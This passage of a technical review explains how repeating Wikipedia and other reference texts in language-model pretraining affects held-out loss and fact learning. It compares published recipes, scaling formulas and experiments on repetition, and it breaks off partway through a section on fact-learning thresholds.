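# How repeating Wikipedia and other reference texts in pretraining affects a model's beliefs and calibration

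## What upsampling is and how often reference texts are repeated

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers make one mainly through pretraining, in which they feed it trillions of words, have it predict each next word, and adjust its internal numbers to make the correct word more probable. Most of those words come from crawls of the public web. A small part comes from reference corpora, which are curated collections of informative text such as Wikipedia, textbooks and scientific papers. Developers often train the model on these several times, but on a typical web page only once or not at all. Upsampling means giving a source more weight in training than its natural size would.

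The argument for upsampling an encyclopedia is that it holds more checked facts per page than the web at large, but is small enough that a model may learn little from a single pass. A model trained on the same article six times could be right more often, but it could also just become more confident, learn to recite the article, or favor it over texts that disagree. Any of these effects can occur without the others, and the evidence on each comes mostly from different experiments.

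Models handle text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses base-2 logarithms, so a probability of one half gives a loss of one bit and a probability of one eighth gives a loss of three. Held-out loss is the loss on text of the same kind that was left out of training. Loss doesn't measure whether text is true, so a true sentence and a false one have the same loss if the model predicts them equally well.

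When training data comes from several sources, training minimises the average of the model's losses on each source, weighted by that source's share of the mixture. Raising Wikipedia's share makes errors on Wikipedia count for more and errors on at least one other source count for less, because the shares add up to one.

### Share and passes

The share, h, is the fraction of all training tokens that come from one source. The number of passes, r, is how many times the model sees the whole of that source (papers also speak of epochs or repetitions). If T is the total number of training tokens and N the number of tokens in the source, then

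r = h × T / N

If an encyclopedia has 5 billion tokens and a training run has 10 trillion, one pass over the encyclopedia makes up 0.05% of the run, and four passes make up 0.2%. A developer can therefore repeat an encyclopedia quite heavily and it will still be almost invisible in a chart of the training mixture.

In small research runs, by contrast, a large share can amount to less than one pass over the source. The models in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), which have 0.6 to 2.5 billion parameters, drew on a 60-billion-token mixture that included 3.62 billion tokens of Wikipedia, or 6.0%. That is 120 times the one-pass share in the example above, but the models trained on only 12 to 50 billion tokens, enough to cover between a fifth and five sixths of Wikipedia once. Gu and colleagues mixed a small set of invented biographies into web text, and there a 10% share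 of a 32-billion-token run came to about 100 passes. (They use r for the share, so anyone comparing formulas has to swap the symbols.) The share is therefore a poor guide to repetition unless the sizes of the run and the source are also known.

### Four practices under one name

In its plainest sense, upsampling means repeating documents. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, describes the usual method, which is to sample without replacement until an epoch boundary, so that the model sees everything in a source once before any of it repeats. The stated aim was to limit overfitting.

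Instead of repeating documents, a developer could multiply the loss on their tokens, say by four. On average this pushes the model in the same direction as four copies would, but the model takes one large step on the text instead of four smaller ones with training on other text in between. The recipes discussed below change how often documents are sampled, so they can't show whether weighting the loss would have the same effect on learning facts.

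*Jais 2* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centred models, uses "domain upsampling" to mean raising the proportion of chosen sources in the last 10% of training. NVIDIA's recipes are similar. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), pretraining switches from a mixture chosen for diversity to one chosen for quality after about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 75% of the total. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives Wikipedia as its example of the high-quality data in the later phase. Wikipedia's share of Nemotron 3 Nano's data is still small, rising from 0.6% in the early phase to 1.3% in the later one, according to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026).

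In the remaining practice, developers score web pages by how closely they resemble some chosen text, which need not be an encyclopedia, and keep the high scorers. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) describes a replica of GPT-3 trained on data that included 12 gigabytes of Wikipedia and 292 gigabytes, about 24 times as much, of web pages "filtered to match the style of Wikipedia". Newer filters often select for other qualities. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) compares a filter that rates educational value with one that selects text resembling a collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. Such filters also change the mix of topics and formats without anyone choosing the new mix, and may bring in a slant along with the style. In tests with models of 1 billion parameters, copying only the educational filter's proportions of topics and formats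 kept up to 84% of its benefit.

### Passes and exposures

An exposure is one occurrence of a fact in the training stream, in any wording and from any source. The total number of exposures is the number of times each source states the fact, multiplied by the number of passes over that source and summed across all sources.

Suppose three Wikipedia articles give the height of a famous mountain, and the web text in the training run gives it 5,000 times. Going from one pass over Wikipedia to four raises the model's exposures to that fact from 5,003 to 5,012, an increase of less than 0.2%. If the population of a small village appears in one Wikipedia article and nowhere else, the same change quadruples the exposures to that fact, from one to four.

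Wikipedia's text turns up in other sources more than most texts do. Other sites copy it, newspapers paraphrase it, and developers now use language models to rewrite it. These versions expose a model to the same facts again without counting as passes over Wikipedia itself. The training mixture in *dQwen3.5* (2026), for example, takes 5% of its tokens from a set of rewritten Wikipedia text. Droste and colleagues trained Soofi S, a German–English model, partly on SYNTH, a synthetic set of 79.6 million samples derived from 58,698 Wikipedia and Wikibooks articles, which is over 1,300 samples per article on average. Not every sample will restate every fact, but a model could see a fact from one of those articles hundreds of times while making fewer than ten passes over Wikipedia.

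Deduplication, by contrast, reduces repetition. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) cut its web crawl from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion by removing exact copies, near copies and repeated passages. If a hundred sites mirror a Wikipedia article word for word, this should leave about one copy, but it does not remove a journalist's paraphrase of the article.

In Gu and colleagues' biography experiments, the number of passes over the text nearly equals the number of exposures to each fact, because the people are invented and each fact occurs once per biography. This makes the experiment clean, but it also means that 100 passes over those biographies are not equivalent to 100 passes over Wikipedia, whose facts can also appear in other texts.

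### Published pass counts

*The Pile* (2021), an English collection of 22 sources that many early open models trained on, includes English Wikipedia three times in each full pass over the collection. This increases Wikipedia's size from 6.38 GiB to 19.13 GiB, or 1.53% of the collection's bytes. Repetition was common at the time. For example, the GPT-3 replica mentioned above trained for 300 billion tokens on a dataset of 112 billion, an average of 2.7 passes over all its data.

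Training runs have since grown far faster than encyclopedias. According to Wettig and colleagues, developers turned to web crawls because they needed trillions of tokens, and curated sources became a comparatively small addition. If encyclopedias kept their old share of 1.53%, a run of 5.93 trillion tokens, the size of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, would go through that project's encyclopedia collection about 25 times.

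The Allen Institute for AI, which makes the Olmo models, did not upsample Wikipedia. Less than 0.1% of OLMo 2's tokens came from Wikipedia, according to Gu and colleagues. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used 2.51 billion of their 3.69 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks, which is about 0.7 of a pass and 0.04% of the mix. So one of the best-documented recent recipes leaves out part of Wikipedia in its main stage.

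Their reason is that small sources, even valuable ones, may not have an impact at pretraining scale and are better kept for midtraining, a later stage of 100 billion tokens. There they used 3.0 billion tokens of questions and answers that a language model had written from Wikipedia passages. This is more text than the main stage took from Wikipedia, in a stage about one sixtieth as long. In a short trial, adding such questions raised a group of question-answering scores by nearly 2 points over web text alone. Most of the gain was in reading comprehension, where the model is given the passage, so the trial doesn't show better recall.

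Olmo 3's tiny share of Wikipedia may not be optimal. The Olmo team chose its mixture partly by testing many proxy models of 30 million parameters. Gu and colleagues warn that very small models can learn almost nothing from a fact-dense source when it makes up a small share of the data, so tests on them may miss what a large model would learn from it. We can only guess whether this led the team to include less Wikipedia.

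The planned training mixture for Soofi S included five passes over English Wikipedia (about 10 billion tokens) in the main phase and two in the annealing phase, when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) falls. German Wikipedia was to get two passes and then one. The run used about 20 trillion of the planned 23 trillion tokens in the main phase and slightly more than one round of the annealing pool. If it drew evenly from everything, English Wikipedia got closer to 4.3 passes and then 2.1, though these estimates are rough because the token counts are approximate. English Wikipedia got fewer passes in the annealing phase but made up a larger share of the tokens, 0.32% against 0.22%, because that phase is shorter.

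| Recipe | Wikipedia text available | Share of tokens | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Pile* | 6.38 GiB | 1.53% (of bytes) | 3.0 |
| *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* | 3.62 billion tokens | 6.0% | 0.2 to 0.8, depending on model |
| Ettinger and colleagues, main stage | 3.69 billion tokens, with Wikibooks | 0.04% | about 0.7 |
| Droste and colleagues, English, main phase | 10 billion tokens | 0.22% | 5 planned |
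| Droste and colleagues, English, annealing | 10 billion tokens | 0.32% | 2 planned |

The Soofi S mixture includes five passes over Wikipedia, but it repeats other sources too. The best English web pages got up to three passes, mathematics four, and the top tenth of one German web collection 8.4. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives averages of 1.51 passes for English web text, 2.32 for code and 2.11 for science and engineering. In recipes like these, it is no longer true that a model sees the web once and an encyclopedia several times, so any extra weight on Wikipedia is relative to web text that is also repeated. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) finds no single best number of repetitions, because the best number rises with the training budget and falls as the source gets larger.

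### Repeating the best web pages

Olmo 3 does repeat text, but by the quality of the page. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality bands. For each topic they then fitted a curve that sets how many copies of each band go into training. With x as the quality percentile, from 0 to 1, the curve is zero below a = 0.40, and above that it is

f(x) = C · (x − a)^p · e^(λ(x − a))

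They chose C, p and λ so that the area under the curve gives the target number of tokens for the topic and no band averages more than seven copies. They drop the worst 40% of pages, and for the rest, the number of copies rises with quality to a maximum in the top 5%.

To test this, they trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, repeating data as often as it would be repeated in a run of 4.51 trillion tokens. The rival method keeps only the top pages and repeats them all equally. Scores are the loss on benchmark tasks relative to the length of the text, measured in bits per byte, so lower is better.

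| Pages used | Copies | Questions and answers | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 1.1 | 1.042 | 0.863 | 0.943 |
| Top 30% | 1.8 | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Top 10% | 5.6 | 1.041 | 0.858 | 0.939 |
| Top 5% | 11.1 | 1.065 | 0.843 | 0.930 |
| Quality-aware curve | varies | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.719 |

The curve scores best in every column, beating the best flat slice by 0.031 on questions and answers, 0.103 on mathematics and 0.161 on code. The gain was therefore smallest on the tasks closest to factual knowledge. In a separate comparison, the curve also combined well with topic mixing. On questions and answers, where lower scores are better, the two together scored 0.993, compared with 1.005 for topic mixing alone and 1.022 for quality upsampling alone.

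The test provides limited evidence about repetition because it also changes the variety of the text. Going from the top 30% of pages to the top 5% raises the number of copies from 1.8 to 11.1, but it also removes five sixths of the pages. The question-answering score got worse and the mathematics score got better, and we can't tell from these rows how much of either change came from repetition rather than lost variety. The repeated texts are also web pages, not encyclopedias. Finally, a model's average probability on benchmark answers can improve even if the model becomes more biased or more overconfident.

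### What developers leave out

To work out the passes over Wikipedia one needs the share, the size of the run and the size of the source. Few developers publish all three. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked 41 releases with downloadable weights against 24 disclosure criteria. Only three met the criterion on domain composition, which concerns the kinds of text in the training data. Among the 27 releases that offer weights but limited access to data and code, none met it. (Missing the criterion means that the disclosure fell short, which is not the same as total silence.)

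A developer may also disclose less over time. Meta's report on Llama 1 named its data sources and their sampling proportions, but Islam and Zaman found no equivalent breakdown by source in the later Llama reports. Other developers publish tables too coarse to isolate encyclopedia text. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) groups it with news and articles in a row labelled "Etc.", and none of the five rows in the Beam table is for encyclopedias.

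The audit doesn't cover models without public weights, which include the strongest ones, and their developers haven't published comparable figures. Any statement about how many times those models were trained on Wikipedia is therefore a guess based on open recipes, which range from 0.7 passes to more than six.

### The missing experiment

Finding out what the extra passes do to a model requires measuring several things that people usually group together as "knowing". Factual recall means answering a factual question correctly without a text in the prompt that contains the answer. Belief, as a measurable disposition, means the answer a model favours across different wordings of a question, together with the probability it gives that answer. If a model dates a treaty to 1848 in nine wordings out of ten, at an average probability of 85%, then that is its belief, even if the date is wrong.

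Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often its answers are correct, measured over many answers. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are correct. A model can recall more facts than before and still be worse calibrated if its confidence has grown faster than its accuracy.

No published experiment appears to change only the number of passes over an encyclopedia and then measure recall, trust in sources, bias and calibration in the same models. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) comes closest, with a theoretical result. It analyzes a learner with one adjustable number that must cover both atomic and composite facts. The learner accepts a statement as true if the statement falls within a certain radius of that number. As the training mixture shifts, recall of composite facts rises and recall of atomic facts falls.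 At a fixed radius, the rate of false acceptances stays the same in the limit. It rises only when the radius is widened to recover the lost recall. This is a reason to measure recall and false statements together, but the analysis varies the mix of fact types and doesn't model an encyclopedia or the number of passes over it.

The experiment would also be hard to control, because every extra pass over Wikipedia in a run of fixed length displaces other text. With the 60-billion-token mixture described earlier, three more passes would displace about 11 billion tokens, 18% of the total, and a change in bias or calibration might come from the missing web text. In a run of 10 trillion tokens, three more passes over a 5-billion-token encyclopedia would displace only 0.15%. That would be a fair test, but it would take several full-scale pretraining runs that are otherwise almost identical, and few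 developers could afford them.

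## How many passes lower the loss on reference text

Nobody has run that experiment, but researchers have studied one of its outcomes, held-out loss, in thousands of smaller training runs. The loss usually falls over the first few passes. After enough passes, the model overfits, which means it keeps getting better at the pages it has seen but gets worse at new pages of the same kind.

Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that up to about four passes over a dataset are nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text, a rule of thumb many developers still use. Smaller gains continued to about 16 passes and ran out by about 40.

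They repeated the entire dataset, however, so their models got no new text after the first pass. A model that trains on an upsampled encyclopedia still gets fresh web text between passes. It keeps learning general English from that text, whose variety also makes it harder for the model to fit the peculiarities of the repeated articles. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, by Anastasiia Sedova and colleagues at Apple, tests how much this matters in more than 2,000 training runs. The best number of passes over the repeated text reached 15 to 20.

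### What another pass is worth

Sedova and colleagues describe the falling value of repeated text with a formula. If a source has N tokens and the model makes r passes over it, the passes count as D tokens of fresh text, where

D = N(1 + ρ(r)) and ρ(r) = r₁(1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁))

The constant r₁ sets how slowly repeats lose value and must be estimated from training runs. If r₁ were 5, for example, two passes would count as 1.9, four as about 3.3, and 16 as about 5.8. The total never exceeds 1 + r₁, or six in this example, however long training continues.

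The web text comes in next. With T the total number of training tokens and h the share of the repeated source, the effective data for the whole run is

D_eff = (1 − h)T + τD

Here τ is the number of web tokens that one reference token is worth for predicting reference text. The predicted loss is E + A/D_eff^α + γh, where E is the loss that remains however much data is used, γh is a penalty proportional to the share h, and the constants again come from fitting.

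In a run of fixed length, each extra pass over an encyclopedia of N tokens replaces N tokens of web text. With r₁ = 5, and ignoring the penalty on the share, going from one pass to four removes 3N web tokens and adds 2.3N effective reference tokens. That lowers the loss if a reference token is worth more than about 1.3 web tokens. Going from four passes to 16 removes 12N web tokens and adds only 2.5N effective reference tokens, so a reference token would have to be worth more than about 4.8 web tokens. These thresholds don't depend on the size of the encyclopedia.

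The formula is useful but rough. When the researchers fitted it to the first half of training and tested it on the second, it explained about 95% of the variation in loss for German text and 80% for a mixture with Wikipedia and scientific papers. A developer who used it to choose the share would, in the median case, waste 26% of the training tokens compared with the best share. With the alternative formulas, the waste would be between 31% and 88%.

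Like any formula that only discounts repeated tokens, it also can't describe overfitting at a fixed share, because more training always raises D_eff and so lowers the predicted loss. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) reports such overfitting in single-source training. About a quarter of the repeated runs that could be compared with a single pass over the same text ended up worse than that single pass.

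They therefore measured the value of repeats directly. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on web text for up to 16 passes, and worked out how much fresh text would have given the same loss. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. Over eight passes, the average repeated token was worth nothing or less when the run had only 5 training tokens per parameter, but about 0.65 of a fresh token when it had 300. The average falls to one half after roughly

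2.7 × (T/P)^0.24

passes, where P is the number of parameters. That comes to about five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 300. These models trained without weight decay or dropout, two common ways to limit overfitting, so typical runs may tolerate somewhat more.

### Why the best numbers disagree

In published studies, the best number of passes over encyclopedia text ranges from 3 to 48. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found the lowest loss at 3 to 4 passes for Wikipedia and 5 to 6 for mathematics. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026) used text derived from Wikipedia and found the lowest loss at 24 passes for an 80-million-parameter model and at higher counts for smaller models. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) used WikiText, a selection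 of Wikipedia's best articles, and found the lowest loss at 5 to 24 passes, depending on model size.

| Experiment | Repeated text | Model size (parameters) | Effect of an extra pass | Passes at the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedova and colleagues | German web text, 50 million to 1 billion tokens | 101 to 805 million | Replaces English web text | up to 15–20 |
| Sedova and colleagues | Wikipedia, 10 to 500 million tokens, with scientific papers | 101 million | Replaces web text | about 30 for the smallest pools, under 7 for the largest |
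| Li and colleagues | Wikipedia, 2.5% to 10% of the run per pass | several sizes | Replaces web text | 3–4 |
| Wang and Kanamori | Wikipedia-derived text, 100 million tokens | 35, 50 and 80 million | Lengthens the run | 48, 32 and 24 |
| Zhou and colleagues | WikiText, 117 million tokens | 30 million to 1.17 billion | Replaces web text | about 24, falling to about 5 |
| Chai and Xiong | Web text alone, 1 billion tokens | 127 million to 2 billion | Lengthens the run | 15.3, falling to 3.6 |

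Much of the disagreement comes from what else changes in a run when a pass is added. Wang and Kanamori kept the repeated text at 80% of the tokens, so each extra pass also added 25 million web tokens and lengthened training. Their one-pass run had only 125 million tokens in total, while their 24-pass run had 3 billion. The 80-million-parameter model's loss was 6.225 nats in the one-pass run and 2.905 in the 24-pass run (a nat is about 1.44 bits). But a model has barely begun to learn English after 125 million tokens, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from repetition.

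In a separate test on mathematical text, they held the run at 4 billion tokens and varied the repeated text's share of it instead. A 50-million-parameter model had the same loss, 0.748 nats, at 8 passes and at 16. At 32 passes, when the repeated text took up 80% of the run, the loss rose to 0.978 nats.

The best number of passes also depends on the size of the pool relative to the run, at least when that size varies widely. In Li and colleagues' experiments, four passes over Wikipedia took between 10% and 40% of all training tokens. For the smallest German pool that Sedova and colleagues used, one pass took about 0.5% of the run for their 101-million-parameter model and 0.1% for a 539-million-parameter one, so twenty passes still left most of the run for other text. Their largest Wikipedia pool was about 5% of the run, and there the best number dropped below seven, not far from the three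 to four that Li and colleagues found. But Li and colleagues also varied their pool fourfold and saw almost no change in the optimum (a correlation of 0.018), so the web text that repeats displace can't fully explain the difference.

Model size pulls in different directions depending on the design. Chai and Xiong found that the cost of repeating a whole dataset, compared with fresh text, depends mainly on

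z = (r − 1) × P / N

The ratio z is the number of extra passes divided by the number of distinct tokens per parameter. If the pool stays the same and the model grows, z rises and the best number of passes falls, as it did for Wang and Kanamori. If the pool grows along with the model, z barely changes. Li and colleagues kept both the training tokens and the distinct reference tokens in proportion to model size, and the best number of passes rose slightly in larger models. An encyclopedia doesn't grow when a developer builds a bigger model, so the fixed pool is usually more realistic, although longer training runs offset some of the effect.

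Some of the conflict remains unexplained. The smallest model in *Repetition Mismatch* had about 125 training tokens per parameter, and one pass over WikiText took about 3% of its run. Both figures fall within the range that Li and colleagues appear to have covered, yet the optimum was 24 passes instead of three or four. The selection of articles or the training settings may account for the difference. The two groups that compared kinds of text also disagree about which kinds tolerate repetition. Li and colleagues found that sources with a lower loss benefit from more passes (a correlation of −0.944), whereas Chai and Xiong found that heavy repetition did the most harm with computer code, the most predictable source. Chai and Xiong trained on each source alone, without web text.

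One of the German experiments is probably the closest to a modern run in its proportions. It used a pool of 50 million tokens, a model of 539 million parameters and a run of about 54 billion tokens, each roughly a hundredth of the size in a modern run with a 5-billion-token encyclopedia, a 54-billion-parameter model and 5.4 trillion training tokens. The best share for the pool was 1.9% of the run, or about 20 passes. If that carried over, even the five or six passes in the more generous published recipes would be too few to minimize the loss on encyclopedia text. It may well not, because German text adds something that English web text lacks almost entirely, while much of Wikipedia's content is already on the web.

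The exact number of passes often matters little. For the 80-million-parameter model, the loss was only 0.008 nats higher with 16 passes than with 24, though it was 0.139 nats higher with 36. Sedova and colleagues also found wide ranges of passes that performed almost equally well, especially for small pools.

### When more fresh text is available

A developer who has used all of Wikipedia can only repeat it or train on something else, but one who has used part of it can also add the remaining articles. To compare repeats with fresh articles, Li and colleagues held the total share of Wikipedia text constant and replaced some articles with repeats of the others. Two passes over half as much text raised the loss modestly, and more passes raised it sharply. For mathematics, four passes over a quarter as much text were almost as good as fresh text, in line with the older rule.

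This is consistent with their optimum of three to four passes, because in that comparison the repeats replaced web text. Training on an article three times can be better than training on web pages and still be much worse than training on three different articles. When a recipe makes only 0.7 of a pass over its encyclopedia text, as Olmo 3's main stage does, adding the missing articles should therefore help more than repeating the ones already included.

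Repeating a source seems to harm mostly the loss on that source. When Li and colleagues replaced fresh mathematics with repeats, the loss on scientific papers and news barely changed. In Wang and Kanamori's 50-million-parameter model, increasing the passes from 32 to 48 raised the loss on Wikipedia-derived text by 0.033 nats but lowered it on web text by 0.020, as the longer run included more web text.

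Developers who select web pages by quality face a similar choice, since a looser filter gives them more distinct text. Sedova and colleagues compared the top 1% of pages with the top 10%. After 30 billion training tokens, the best loss was 2.80 with the top 1% and 2.33 with the top 10%. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, trained two models of 850 million parameters. One model's training mixture repeated the best 5% of web pages about 16 times, and the other's repeated them about 10 times. The two models did equally well early on, but the one with more repetition improved more slowly later and finished worse. The mixtures also differed in how much lower-quality text they contained, so repetition may not explain the whole difference.

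### Why small trials mislead

Developers usually choose a mixture by testing several shares of encyclopedia text in short runs. With the same share, a run one-sixteenth as long makes one-sixteenth as many passes over the encyclopedia. The model never reaches the point where repetition hurts, so a large share looks better in the trial than it will be in the full run. Zhou and colleagues call this repetition mismatch.

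In the full run of 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture for a 1.17-billion-parameter model was 15% WikiText and 85% web text, or about five passes over WikiText. Choosing the mixture from a trial with one sixteenth of the tokens would have meant using no web text at all. Training only on WikiText amounts to about two passes over it in the short trial but 32 in the full run.

Their remedy is to shrink the sources along with the run. The trial uses a sixteenth of the WikiText articles and a sixteenth of the tokens, so any given share produces the same number of passes as at full scale. This cut the error from 0.85 to 0.10, and from 0.75 to 0.05 in a model of 757 million parameters.

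The method did worse than the ordinary trial for the smallest model (30 million parameters), with an error of 0.55 against 0.25, because that model needs many passes and had too little distinct text left to learn from. For the largest model, extrapolating from trials at three or four lengths without matched passes was more accurate than the method, but those trials used 44% and 94% of the full run's tokens. A single trial was also no longer enough when the mixture had two curated sources instead of one.

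The best number of passes for a small model can be a poor choice for a larger one. In Wang and Kanamori's tests on biomedical papers and court decisions, using an 80-million-parameter model's best number of passes for a 520-million-parameter model raised the loss by 0.854 nats on the papers and 2.492 nats on the decisions. They suggest using the curves from several small models to pick three candidates, then testing all three at the larger size. In their tests, the three always included the best of the seven counts they had originally planned to try. Li and colleagues propose a simpler safeguard. If both models are trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, a number of passes that is safe for the small model should also be safe for the large one.

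### When the passes happen

Most training runs lower the learning rate toward the end. Li and colleagues started this decay after 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of training, or kept the rate constant, and found that the loss rose after fewer passes when the decay began earlier. They suggest that a model fits repeated text more closely when the learning rate is low. Their main experiments used a constant rate, which allowed the most passes before the loss rose, so three to four passes over Wikipedia may be too many for a similar run with a long decay.

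The spacing of repeats also affects the loss. When Chai and Xiong repeated each block of text several times in a row instead of once per pass through the whole dataset, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Shuffling the blocks within each pass changed the loss by less than 0.01.

Developers often put their curated text near the end of pretraining, as in the Nemotron and Soofi S recipes. Blakeney, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Does your data spark joy?*, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. For the last 20% of the run, they dropped most of the web text and raised the share of specialized sources, including Wikipedia, from 7% to 35%. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, rose from 35.7 to 42.6, and the score on a group of world-knowledge tests rose from 41.8 to 44.2. Of the durations they tried, changing the mix for the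 last 10% gave the best results on both, and 30% was worse than 20%.

The specialized sources held about 143 billion tokens, and even with the late upsampling the model went through them only about 0.9 times on average. The improvement therefore came from the timing and the mixture, not repetition. It is also unclear whether encyclopedia text caused the improvement. Removing the mathematical sources from the late phase while keeping everything else lowered the world-knowledge score to 39.1, below that of the model with no upsampling.

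Valuable text may help most when it comes before the very end of training. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, trained models of 610 million parameters and put the same 5 billion tokens of code-heavy text into a different tenth of the run each time. They also measured a finished model's loss on the text from every stage of its own training. The code-heavy text helped most in the stage where this loss was lowest. When the learning rate dropped abruptly after 70% of training, the best stage came before the drop. When the rate fell steadily to zero, the loss was lowest on text from slightly before the end. These tests didn't repeat any text, so they don't show where a third or fourth pass over an encyclopedia would help most.

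### Adding curated sources to well-filtered web text

All these choices make sense only if the encyclopedia improves the mixture. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project for comparing training datasets, tested this with models of about a billion parameters. For each of four web collections, it compared training on the web text alone with training on a mixture of 67% web text and 33% Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and answers from the Stack Exchange forums. The scores are averages over 22 tasks, scaled so that random guessing gets 0 and perfect accuracy gets 100.

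| Web collection | Web text alone | With curated sources | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 | +2.2 |
| RedPajama's web portion | 24.0 | 25.7 | +1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 | +1.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 29.9 | −1.2 |

The better the web text was, the less the curated sources helped, and for the most strictly filtered collection they lowered the score. The score on a wider set of 53 tasks also fell, by 1.0. This is evidence against adding curated text to every mixture by default, but it is weak evidence about Wikipedia alone, because the five sources were added together, at a total share many times larger than encyclopedias have in recent recipes. The project also couldn't properly measure how much scores vary between training runs.

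The same project also tested choosing web pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia. This worked less well than choosing pages that resembled instructions and plain-language explanations. Models with 7 billion parameters scored 35.7 with the Wikipedia filter and 41.0 with the other.

### What held-out loss leaves out

Benchmark scores and held-out loss can disagree, and neither directly measures whether a model has learned what an encyclopedia says. Suppose an article that the model never saw contains the sentence "The parish had 412 inhabitants at the 2011 census." The model can learn from repeated passes over other articles that such sentences are common and where the number goes, which lowers its loss on most of the words. But however many passes it makes, it won't learn that the number is 412 unless another source gives the figure.

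Developers upsample an encyclopedia largely so that the model learns the articles in the training data, but held-out loss doesn't measure how well the model learned them. Wang and Kanamori measured how much performance can differ between training text and held-out text. After one pass, their 50-million-parameter model had a loss 0.129 nats lower on passages that overlapped heavily with its training text than on clean ones. After 48 passes, the difference was 0.579 nats. In a model that trained equally long without the repeated text, it was 0.074 nats.

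The model may therefore still be learning facts from the repeated articles after its loss on new articles starts to rise, or it may just be memorizing their wording. The number of passes that minimizes held-out loss could be too few for the model to recall a village's population, yet enough for it to copy passages word for word. Finding out requires testing the model on the articles it was trained on and counting how often each fact came up during training.

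## Which facts a model learns when their source is repeated

Gu and colleagues trained models on a mixture of invented biographies and web text, then asked the models for details such as a person's date of birth or employer.

One might expect the models to learn a few more biographies each time the share goes up. Instead, a model of 70 million parameters learned almost none at any share up to 0.25, and beyond that its accuracy rose quickly. A model of 410 million parameters was still near zero at a share of 0.3 but reached about 80% at 0.4. (The larger model had more people to learn, so each of them came up less often at a given share.)

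Longer training didn't get the small model past the threshold. At a share of 0.2, it could recall almost nothing after seeing each biography roughly 3,000 times, which takes about 480 billion tokens of training. A few hundred exposures at a high share produced better recall.

### Why there is a threshold

Gu and colleagues explain this by the limited amount of information that a fixed number of parameters can hold. Training lowers the average loss, so the model should store a fact only if doing so lowers that average more than any other use of the same capacity would. They compare this to packing a knapsack with the items that are worth most for their weight.

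Let f be how often a fact comes up per training token, and b the number of bits it takes to store. For example, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave each invented person one of 67,200 equally likely dates of birth, so b is about 16. Storing a date lowers the model's loss by about 16 bits each time the date comes up, so its average loss falls by f × b bits per token. Because the date takes up b bits of capacity, each bit of capacity lowers the average loss by f bits per token, however long or complicated the fact is.

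The model could also use that bit to predict web text better. The loss on web text falls with capacity M roughly as

C + A / M^α

where C, A and α are constants. The slope of this curve gives the saving from one more bit, which is αA / M^(α+1). It applies only to the web's share of the tokens, 1 − h. Storing the fact is therefore the better use if

f > (1 − h) × αA / M^(α+1)

The threshold frequency is inversely proportional to model capacity raised to the power α + 1. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so spending an extra bit of capacity there lowers the loss by less, and rarer facts become worth storing. Gu and colleagues measured the threshold in models of different sizes and found an exponent of 1.152. Since 10^1.152 is about 14.2, a model ten times larger can learn facts that appear one fourteenth as often.

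This would explain why longer training didn't help. The frequency f is the number of exposures divided by the total number of training tokens, so a longer run with the same share leaves f unchanged. The explanation also fits a result in *Hubble* (2025), where models of 1 and 8 billion parameters saw the same inserted texts in runs of 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The models memorized those texts less well in the longer runs, where the texts were a smaller fraction of the training data.

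The jump was sudden, however, largely because all the invented people appeared equally often and so crossed the threshold together. Some facts in an encyclopedia are repeated on thousands of web pages, while others appear only in a single article, so raising the encyclopedia's share of the training data should bring them over the threshold a few at a time.

At a share of 0.25, the 70-million-parameter model saw each biography about once every 128 million tokens. If that is its threshold, and if the exponent holds for much larger models, a run of 10 trillion tokens would require roughly the following.

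| Model size (parameters) | One exposure every | Exposures needed in the run |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 128 million tokens | 78,000 |
| 7 billion | 26 billion tokens | 390 |
| 70 billion | 370 billion tokens | 27 |
| 700 billion | 5.2 trillion tokens | 2 |

The lower rows go far beyond the sizes in the experiment. The formula also assumes that a model stores everything worth storing, but a real model may need many exposures to learn a fact even when it has spare capacity, so the last row is probably too optimistic.

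### Too little room, or too much forgetting

*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) accepts that there is a threshold but disputes the explanation. In its account, each relevant passage moves the model a little closer to the right prediction, and training on everything else moves it back. If φ, from 0 to 1, is how much of the necessary machinery is in place, it changes at the rate

c × G(φ) − D(φ)

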